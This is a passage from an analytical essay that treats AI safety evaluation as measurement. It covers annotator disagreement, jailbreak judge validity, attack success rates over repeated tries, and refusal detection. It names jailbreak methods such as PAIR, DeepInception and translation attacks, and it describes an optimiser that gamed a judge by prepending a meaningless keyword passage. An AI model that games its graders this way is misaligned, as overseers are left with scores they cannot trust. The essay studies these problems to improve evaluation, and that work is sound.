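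The systematised concept defines what metrologists call the measurand, the quantity to be measured. Writing the concept down lets people debate what to measure separately from how well the classifier measures it. Anyone, including the people the speech targets, can join the debate about what to measure without knowing anything about classifiers.

An explicit definition does not necessarily make a classifier's labels more consistent. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, either no definition of hate speech, two articles of Bulgarian law, or a Reddit rule. With either definition, the model's simulated labels became less consistent and its probabilities more overconfident. But Santos adjusted the probabilities using the test set's labels, which follow neither definition, so a model that applied Bulgarian law correctly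 could look overconfident. A fair test of a definition needs reference labels that follow the same definition.

### Evidence that an instrument is valid

Social scientists ask whether an instrument has construct validity, meaning that its results reflect the concept it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for it, which appear in the table as questions about a hate-speech classifier.

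| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the labels look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the classifier follow it? |
| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of other instruments for the same concept? |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from results for something else, such as merely angry text? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related events outside the test? |
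| Hypothesis | Do they confirm things already known about hate speech? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone uses the results? |

The usual check in machine learning, agreement with a labelled dataset, covers only a small part of this list. If the labels leave out slurs, for example, a classifier could agree with them perfectly and still fail on content validity. A classifier that passes most of these tests could still have bad consequences. If a company deletes everything the classifier flags, it may silence members of a minority who write about abuse they have received.

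Poor agreement with another instrument is also hard to interpret. A classifier for speech that promotes violence should disagree with one for speech that denies people's standing, even if both work perfectly. The difference can be treated as an error only after checking that both instruments measure the same systematised concept. The same check is needed for the 34% disagreement in DICES, where the experts write the raters' guidelines and may have a stricter idea of "unsafe" than the crowd.

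### What a majority vote decides

Dataset makers usually combine several annotators' labels into one by majority vote. This works well when the disagreements come from slips, but when annotators disagree about the policy or about harm itself, the voting rule becomes part of the definition of harmful. Suppose five annotators label 1,000 responses. All five call 50 harmful, three call another 30 harmful, two call another 60 harmful, and all five call the remaining 860 harmless.

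| Rule | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| All five annotators say "harmful" | 5.0% |
| Drop responses on which they disagree | 5.5% |
| Majority vote | 8.0% |
| Average share of annotators who say "harmful" | 9.2% |
| At least one annotator says "harmful" | 14.0% |

Every row uses the same labels, so the 9-point gap between the lowest and highest rates comes entirely from the rule. Sampling gives the 5.0% figure a standard uncertainty of only about 0.7 points.

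Adding annotators makes a majority label more repeatable, but it does not settle whether the majority should decide. Suppose 40% of potential annotators would call a response harmful. By majority vote, a random panel of three will label it harmful 35% of the time, and a panel of 104 only about 1.5% of the time. The larger panel will almost always label the response not harmful, although 40% of potential annotators would disagree.

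Dropping disputed texts makes the labels clearer but changes the test. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a panel of seven automated judges whose agreement was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges that focus on whether a model complied differed systematically from judges that look for listed categories of harm. To get clear labels, the team kept only responses that no judge called harmful or that at least five did. This leaves few borderline cases, as did Hu's removal of texts with middling toxicity ratings, so a classifier's error rates will probably be lower than on ordinary responses.

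Other methods keep the disagreement. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines the verdicts of three guard models into five levels of safety. The top and bottom levels require a unanimous verdict, and the middle three record different kinds of split. Like Rockwell hardness numbers, the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. However, disagreement between guard models may reflect their training more than disagreement between people.

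A developer can also let particular groups veto a "safe" label. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, for about 10% of the items in their datasets, annotators chosen regardless of culture would label the item safe, but people with one of four broad sets of cultural values would consider it unsafe. Calling these items false negatives assumes that one group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. That may be a good rule for a product sold worldwide, but it is a choice about values. Dividing people into more groups would also tend to produce more objections.

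### When one annotator would accept both labels

A single annotator may also find both labels defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most annotation forms hide it by requiring exactly one answer.

Suppose 20% of annotators consider a response clearly harmful, 50% consider it clearly harmless, and 30% would accept either label, but everyone must pick one. If those 30% choose at random, 35% of the answers will be "harmful". If they all choose "harmful" out of caution, the figure is 50%, and if they all choose "harmless", it is 20%. The annotators' opinions are the same in all three cases. A result of 35% could also come from annotators who had no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying opinions from such forced choices unless the instructions specify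 what to do when more than one answer is reasonable.

Comparing forced choices can make a good judge look bad. A judge and people might agree on which responses are borderline, but the judge might label them harmful where people label them harmless. Its labels would then differ from theirs even though it interprets the texts equally well.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They asked each judge for a single label and also for every label that could reasonably apply. The human data contained only single labels, so the team had to model which labels people would have chosen if allowed more than one. They varied the probability β that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example with random choices, β is 0.15 / 0.65, or 0.23.

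The team then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by agreement with the full sets of acceptable labels. In the toxicity task of an earlier version of the study, which had eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first on the modelled sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

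The size of the effect depends on β, which nobody measured for the human raters. The team instead varied it over the range they found in the judges, which on one task was 0.10 to 0.53. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real annotators. Most of the tasks were also unrelated to safety.

As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable. For existing datasets, collecting answers both with and without this option for only 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their simulations.

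### One interval or two rates

Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a "maybe" option. A strict reading counts "maybe" as harmless, and a loose reading counts it as harmful. The judge's 240 flags stay the same, but its error rates change, because some flags are false alarms on the strict reading and correct on the loose one. The corrected harm rate is 6% on the strict reading and 11% on the loose one. The original forced choices gave 8.75%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.56 percentage points from the three-term budget.

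The GUM has a standard method for a value known only to lie between two limits. It treats every value between them as equally likely, which is a rectangular distribution, and divides half the width by √3:

2.5 / √3 = 1.44 points

Adding this to the budget as definitional uncertainty gives a combined standard uncertainty of √(1.564² + 1.443²) = 2.13 points. With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 8.75% ± 4.3 points instead of ± 3.1.

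There is a good case for including annotator disagreement in the stated uncertainty. The GUM lists an incomplete definition of the measurand as a possible source of uncertainty, and "harmful under the policy" is incompletely defined if competent annotators can apply it in two ways. Leaving this out would make the result look more certain than it is, because another laboratory could follow the same policy just as carefully and get 11%. The wider interval, from 4.5% to 13.0%, includes the results from both readings of the policy.

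The larger uncertainty budget also helps the developer decide what to improve. Definitional uncertainty makes up 46% of the variance. Labelling 400 more harmless texts would reduce the combined uncertainty from 2.13 to 1.94 points, while rewriting the policy to remove the ambiguity would reduce it to 1.56. Without the term for definitional uncertainty, the developer might keep paying for labels when the policy needs rewriting. If a regulator's limit is 15%, one interval that stays below it on either reading of the policy may be enough.

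The argument against treating this disagreement as uncertainty is that, under the VIM, changing the definition changes the measurand. On this view, 6% and 11% are correct values of two different measurands. A rectangular distribution would make sense if the true rate lay somewhere between them and the developer didn't know where. But perhaps nobody holds a reading that gives 8.5%. If only the two readings exist and each is equally likely, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the combined uncertainty is 2.95 points. The data don't show which distribution to use, and they don't rule out a third group proposing a reading that gives 3%.

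A single interval can also hide the fact that two chatbots rank differently on the two readings. Suppose a second chatbot has a harm rate of 8% on the strict reading and 9% on the loose one. The first chatbot is safer on the strict reading and the second is safer on the loose reading, but both have a midpoint of 8.5%. Someone who saw only the midpoints and their intervals would conclude that the chatbots were about equally safe. The choice between them depends on how much one cares about the borderline responses, which more measurement cannot determine.

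Which side is right depends on why the readings differ. If the policy's writers had one meaning in mind but worded it badly, one reading is correct and the developer doesn't yet know which. Until the writers clarify the wording, the extra 1.44 points are a reasonable way to express that doubt, though the developer should give more weight to the reading the writers probably meant. If the readings come from different views of harm, neither is the single correct one, and the developer should report 6% and 11% separately, each with its own sampling uncertainty.

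When the cause is unclear, reporting both rates is safer. A reader can calculate a single interval from the two rates but can't recover the two rates from 8.75% ± 4.3 points. Separate rates also make versions easier to compare. If a new version scores 4% and 8%, it has improved on both readings, even though wide intervals around the two midpoints would overlap.

Someone still has to choose which readings to publish. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a questionnaire in which people who use language models as judges state the systematised concept, what their criteria miss and whose values the criteria embed. Written answers take far less work than a second set of labels and could help a developer decide which alternative reading is worth measuring, but they cannot show how much that reading would change the harm rate.

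## Jailbreak judges: the same instrument on different samples

A judge's error rates can change with the texts it labels, whichever interpretation of "harmful" a developer adopts, and jailbreak tests produce some of the strangest texts.

In a jailbreak test, researchers take a list of harmful requests that a model would normally refuse, apply a jailbreak method, or attack, to each one and collect the model's responses. A judge labels the responses, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which it labels the response as complying. Researchers use this rate to compare attacks and to compare how well models resist them. Depending on the attack, a response may be garbled, half translated or written as fiction, but judges are trained mostly on more ordinary harmful text.

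### Commutability

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem. Fresh blood does not keep, so they often check instruments with processed samples, and the processing can change an instrument's reading without changing the amount of the substance being measured. A reference sample is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to patients' samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, warn that calibrating with a non-commutable sample can make different methods agree less than before.

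For example, suppose a laboratory method and a portable glucose meter both read 6.0 mmol/L on a patient's blood. On a processed sample with the same glucose content, the laboratory method reads 6.0 and the meter reads 6.6. If a technician adjusts the meter to read 6.0 on the processed sample, it will read about 5.5 on the patient's blood, which it measured correctly before the adjustment.

Under JCGM's VIM entry *commutability of a reference material*, a material is commutable if the relation between two measurement procedures' results for it is close to the relation between their results for other materials, usually routine samples. A sample can therefore be commutable for one instrument and not for another. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five portable glucose meters with a laboratory analyser. Commercial control samples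 failed or gave an inconclusive result on all five meters. Whole-blood samples that the researchers prepared passed on three or four of the five, depending on the concentration.

*Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018), from the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM), explains how to run such a test. Staff measure the reference material and a panel of patients' samples with both procedures. They calculate the average difference between the procedures for the patients' samples, then for the reference material. The material is commutable if the gap between these two differences, including its uncertainty, is entirely within a limit fixed in advance, and non-commutable if it is entirely outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

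The limit should depend on how large an error must be to affect medical decisions. An older method set it from the scatter in patients' results, so almost any material would pass if the results scattered enough. Linsinger and colleagues used the newer method on three blood-based reference materials for metals, with 42 blood samples for comparison. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and one material failed for lead with one of the methods.

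A developer can test a judge's calibration set in the same way, with the judge and careful human annotators as the two procedures and responses from the jailbreak test as the routine samples. The share of harmful texts differs between the calibration set and the test responses, so the developer has to compare false alarms and misses separately.

The judge in the earlier worked example flagged 20 of 400 harmless calibration texts, or 5%. If it flagged 30 of 200 harmless responses to a new attack, or 15%, the difference would be 10 points, with an expanded uncertainty of 5.5. If the developer had set a limit of 3 points, the whole interval from 4.5 to 15.5 points would lie outside it, so the calibration set would be non-commutable for this attack. With 20 flags instead of 30, the result would be inconclusive. Even if the judge flagged exactly 5% of both sets, the developer would need about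 450 labelled harmless responses to the new attack to bring the uncertainty below 3 points and pass.

People keep inventing new attacks, whereas blood does not change to fool a glucose meter. A calibration set that was commutable for last year's attacks may therefore not be commutable for this year's.

### Four judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) used 6,642 human labels to check how judges perform on jailbreak tests. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B), both directly and using four attacks. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The scores reflect whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

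They then ran four judges on the labelled responses: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison they selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of attack and model, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Youden's J on a balanced set is twice the accuracy minus one, so these are J values of −0.10 and 0.16.

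Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and these effects interacted. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but much easier for the larger Gemma, so a developer could not correct for the attack with one fixed adjustment.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much either. The researchers calculated the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

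On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly disagreed with the human labels, so their agreement did not guarantee that they were right. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on only 17% of the responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Regnault's test of thermometers had the same weakness, because thermometers can agree with each other and all be wrong. A developer who accepts a label because four judges agree on it may be relying on a mistake that all four share.

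The researchers also released a subset of 41 requests on which the judges did better, averaging 70% accuracy. They chose these requests by how accurate the judges had been on them, so accuracy may be lower on new responses. Using the smaller set also changes what the test measures, as dropping disputed texts does.

### How the sample was chosen

The "coin flip" result depends heavily on which responses people labelled. Annotators saw only responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered the responses because a random sample would have been mostly refusals. Most attempts fail, and one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

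But this filter pushes the accuracy of similar judges towards 50%. A judge identical to the filter would flag every response in the balanced set and be correct on half of them, however well it did on the full set. The study therefore shows how badly the four judges catch StrongREJECT's false alarms, but not how well they separate harmful from harmless responses in a complete jailbreak test. This is still useful, because a developer who uses a second judge to correct the first one's false alarms will often fail.

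Because of the filter, nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the harmful ones it missed are also hidden. The researchers corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but does not add back misses. In the earlier worked example, it would turn the 12% flag rate into 7.4%, whereas the full correction gives 8.75%. In one comparison in the paper, the attack with the highest uncorrected success rate had the lowest after this correction. False alarms clearly inflated its rate, but the order could change again if the judge missed more harm from some attacks than from others.

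The paper also misprints its figures, giving 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that responses became rarer as the score rose from 1 to 5. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, and the full set, which the paper calls "relatively balanced", was heavily skewed towards harmless responses.

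### The same classifier at 88%

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reported a much more favourable result in September. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human labels. The first, JailbreakQR, covers 400 responses, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each, was the best judge, with an accuracy of 92.3%. StrongREJECT reached 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier, which had scored 45% and 58% in the other study, reached 88.3%.

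A hypothetical example shows how one judge can produce both kinds of result. Of 1,000 responses to a jailbreak test, 800 are plain refusals, 100 sound compliant but are harmless, and 100 are harmful. The judge passes every refusal, wrongly flags 80 of the harmless responses that sound compliant, and correctly flags 90 of the harmful ones.

| Sample | Correct labels | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
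| All responses | 910 of 1,000 | 91% | 0.81 |
| Without the refusals | 110 of 200 | 55% | 0.10 |

Both rows describe this judge accurately, but using the first for an attack that leaves few refusals can give a very wrong harm rate. Suppose the new attack produces 100 refusals, 800 compliant-sounding harmless responses and 100 harmful ones, so the true harm rate is 10%. The judge flags 73% of the responses. Correcting with the error rates from the first sample raises the estimate to 79%, which is even further from the true rate, just as calibrating the glucose meter on the wrong material made its readings worse.

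Judges can still do well on samples without refusals. Mu's second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and no refusals, yet JADES had an accuracy of 95.2% on it. That accuracy is partly due to the mixture, because only 73 of the responses were harmful and a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 78%. But J does not depend on the mixture, and the published error rates imply a J of about 0.88 for JADES and 0.64 for JailbreakBench, a weaker judge. The filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was much more selective than one that only removes refusals. Of the harmless responses, it kept only those that had already fooled a judge.

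The two studies also used different attacks, target models and annotation criteria for success, so selection may not explain the whole gap. To test this, someone could label a random sample of all the responses in the first study, including those that StrongREJECT passed, and run both groups of judges on it.

Mu's figures have their own weaknesses. JADES and the JailbreakQR dataset come from the same team, as do JailMeter, another of the six judges, and the JailMeter-Eva dataset. A judge and a dataset from the same team may share assumptions about what counts as a successful jailbreak. JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, however, which counts in its favour. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same recent language model, which makes the methods easier to compare, but researchers who use the original versions may get different results.

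### Searching until the judge makes a mistake

Many attacks try repeatedly and count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. This turns a small false alarm rate into a large one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is:

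1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

The attack would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests even if the model never complied. With 10,000 attempts per request, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce an apparent success rate of 63%. Mistakes on the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the apparent rate could be much lower. Still, a specificity measured on single responses is not enough to correct a success rate based on the best of many attempts.

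*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct, one flagged response gives a 22% chance that the model complied, while five give about a 70% chance that it complied in at least one. This again assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge consistently misreads responses to a particular request, five flags provide little more evidence than one.

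An attack can also use the judge's scores to guide its search, as one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* does directly. The researchers followed several attacks over the course of their searches and found that people did not rate the responses as consistently more harmful as the searches went on. They also note a less worrying explanation, which is that their filter had removed most refusals from the start, so an attack that works mainly by preventing refusals would have had little room to improve.

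*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case from outside safety testing, in which a system automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise its scores. One judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the system made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for the model's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the added text was meaningless.

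The developers also tuned a judge to match human labels. It agreed with those labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A judge tuned on a few examples can therefore seem more accurate than it is, even without an attacker.

The opposite error can also build up through selection. Some systems generate many responses, discard those that a safety filter rejects and return the one with the highest quality score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proves that this can favour harmful responses that the filter misses, even when the filter's average error is tiny. If a share ε of responses is harmful but passes the filter, generating on the order of 1/ε responses can be enough to return a harmful one with high probability, provided the quality score favours such responses. When ε is one in 10,000, that would take tens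 of thousands of responses.

For tests of this kind, a developer should measure the judge's error rates on whole searches by having people label the response that the search selected for each request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the attack and another for the final count. This also helps, but only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different readings

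A judge's errors do not cancel out in a comparison of two models, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table adds the sensitivity and specificity that their figures imply.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
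| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more harm from model A and raises more false alarms on model B. A reader would conclude that model A is considerably safer, though the two are equally safe. J is 0.60 for both, so ΔJ would be zero and again wouldn't reveal the problem.

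The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's results in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Without human labels for both models, nobody can tell which order is right.

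*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that researchers should validate a judge for one stated comparison at a time. They can learn little from overall accuracy about whether the judge's errors preserve, enlarge or reverse the difference between two conditions. The check has to cover the outcome they care about, the two conditions they compare, the kinds of cases and how they sample them.

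Errors that depend on the topic also affect tests of recent models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of leading models in July 2026 and checked its judge against 600 human labels. The judge agreed with 89.0% of the labels but missed 33% of the harmful responses in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one domain. If the judge missed a third of harmful biology responses for every attack, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average, below the threshold. The miss rates probably differ between attacks, and 600 labels across several domains are too few to estimate them precisely. Still, a low count in biology is weaker evidence of safety than the same count in cybersecurity.

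### One try or 392

Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading if the rates measure different quantities, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two attacks on Llama 2. For the first attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to choose the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they collected a single response at the end of the attack's search. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The difference between 0.89 and 0.31 could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

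Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment. Under most settings, about 20% of single responses from Llama 2 counted as successes. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose sharply when the settings made the responses more varied.

In another test, they asked Llama 2 each of 160 requests 50 times without any attack, and it complied at least once on 83% of them. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which used a different judge, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model. That comparison gave the attacks about 50 tries and the plain requests only one. Some of the 83% may be false alarms, since highly varied settings also produce incoherent text. Even so, an attack should at least beat the plain request with the same number of tries.

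Success on one try and success on the best of 392 tries are different quantities, and neither is the correct one. The single-try rate describes what happens when someone asks once and gives up, while the best-of-many rate is closer to the risk from a determined attacker. A developer can report both, or plot the success rate against the number of tries.

The requests themselves also have to match what the test is meant to measure. Chu and colleagues had written their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many did not, including one that asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that complying with one would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy at the time, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had concluded that models were especially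 vulnerable in this category, with success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If complying with a request is allowed, the success rate is meaningless even when the judge correctly recognises compliance.

Success rates are also hard to compare between topics, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the requests about adult content were milder.

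Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Using the same procedure for both rates doesn't guarantee either condition, and it isn't strictly necessary. Tests in English and French need different requests and perhaps different judges, but they can share one definition of harm.

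### Later results

Most of the models in these examples date from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. Nguyen and colleagues published new experiments in October 2026 that show the same problems, although they too used small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B). They ran eight attacks on 50 requests and judged the results in three ways. The first counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the second used a trained classifier, and the third used Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written instructions. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks.

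| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The attack that uses less common languages ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for this attack, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier rated DeepInception far lower than Qwen3-30B did and the language attack far higher, so it was not just a stricter or looser version of the other judges.

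Qwen3-30B also helped run two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR, so its final labels were not independent of them. If this had inflated the results, both attacks should look more successful under Qwen3-30B than under the classifier. Of the two, only PAP does, so the table gives no clear sign of bias in either direction.

Changing the number of tries reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests initially led DeepInception 64% to 32%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception then led 66% to 16%. Because the rewriting attack lost both tries and starting points, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

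Nguyen and colleagues also put the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repeated asking did seem to get harmful answers from a model that usually refuses, but checking for refusal phrases gave a rate more than double the researcher's estimate. The team did not repeat the complete experiment or check Qwen3-30B against independent labels, and they make no claim of statistical significance.

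In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a larger test from the same month, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried to control for some of these differences. They gave eight open models the same 264 requests with and without attacks, and used the same group of judges for both. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The paired design removes differences between requests, but it removes the judges' errors only if those errors are the same in both conditions. If the judges wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses to plain requests and 10% of harmless responses to attacks, that alone would add more than 4 points to the gap. Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe, and they left one of the twelve attacks out of the results because the judges could not handle it properly.

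The judges' flags also helped determine which requests were included. A request qualified only if the judges had flagged responses from at least two of twelve models. Among qualifying requests, the selection favoured those that most models had answered safely. If the judges falsely flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently across models, about 12% of requests that never led to a harmful response would still qualify. Two people then picked requests with a clear harmful aim, but this step did not check whether the flagged responses were harmful.

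For three of the larger models, the share of unsafe responses was lower under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may not have understood the altered requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judges may also have made different errors on the two sets of responses. Human labels for a random sample of each model's responses in each condition would show whether the judges caused the drop.

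## Refusal: a concept that seems easy to define

It seems easier to tell whether a chatbot refused a request than whether its answer was harmful. Most people can recognise "I can't help with that" without knowing any chemistry or agreeing on a safety policy. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had two people label each response from five chatbot set-ups as full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. They agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the set-up. By contrast, the expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the DICES conversations. The XSTest annotators were three of the paper's authors, working from their own detailed rules, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

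### Three definitions

Researchers count a response as a refusal on at least three grounds: it contains a refusal phrase, it withholds the requested content, or it declines the harmful part of the request and helps with the rest. A harmless analogy is a library chatbot that must not reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader asks it who the murderer is in one novel and whether the author has written others.

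| Response | Refusal phrase | Withholds the ending | Declines the ending, helps with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I can't give away endings, but it was the gardener." | Yes | No | No |
| "I can't name the murderer, but she has written two more novels." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Finding out is half the fun. She has written two more novels." | No | Yes | Yes |
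| "The library opens at nine." | No | Yes | No |

The refusal rate is 60%, 80% or 40%, depending on the definition, and only one response gets the same verdict under all three.

Published definitions classify the same kinds of response differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if disclaimers surround it. Everything else is a refusal, including nonsense, so the opening hours would count as one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has similar rules. Röttger and colleagues would call the answer about the gardener a partial refusal, because it combines refusing with complying. The judge in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes-or-no label, with 50 for an answer that is partial and heavily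 hedged. *RefusalBench* (2025) uses "refusal" for a different measurand, declining a question that has no answer.

### Phrase matching

The simplest instrument is a list of phrases. XSTest's list labels a response as a refusal if it starts with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or something similar. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same label. But it labelled GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster.

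A phrase list can miss most refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two ways of detecting refusals against human labels on 50 responses to harmful instructions. The phrase list found 36% of the refusals and raised no false alarms. A guard model found 84% and wrongly flagged 12% of the other responses. The percentages imply 25 refusals, so the 36% has a standard uncertainty of about 10 points.

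Other checks were more favourable. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of all 67 responses that a phrase filter had flagged in one dataset, and 63 were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a long answer. But checking only flagged responses can't show how many refusals the filter missed. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared a phrase list with a panel of judge models on 150 responses in *RefusalBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name. The two methods agreed on 146 responses, and the other four were hedged refusals that the list had missed.

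The gap between 36% and near-perfect agreement is probably due largely to how the tested models refuse. Röttger and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 nearly always refused with one stock sentence, while other models' refusals were often long and varied. A phrase list's sensitivity therefore depends on the model being tested, so a developer can't put a single figure for it on a certificate.

### Trained classifiers and judges

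In 2024 Xie and colleagues published one of the first large comparisons of refusal judges. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses to 440 unsafe instructions. Half of the responses were to versions of the instructions rewritten in forms such as slang, other languages and codes. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

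| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the human labels | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the human labels | 0.84 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on 2,640 of the labels, which the same six people had given to other responses to the same 440 instructions. Llama Guard 2 was built to detect unsafe content rather than refusal, so some of its apparent error may come from measuring something else.

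All these judges are old by now. Researchers in 2026 more often give written instructions to a newer general-purpose model, but that model may refuse to classify some responses. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the responses in XSTest, some of which gave instructions for murder, and Röttger and colleagues counted all 11 as compliance. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested judges on other tasks, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none. Verdicts tend to be missing for the most sensitive texts, so dropping those texts biases the rate. Mu tried to avoid this by using an "uncensored" model as the judge.

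### StrongREJECT's refusal gate

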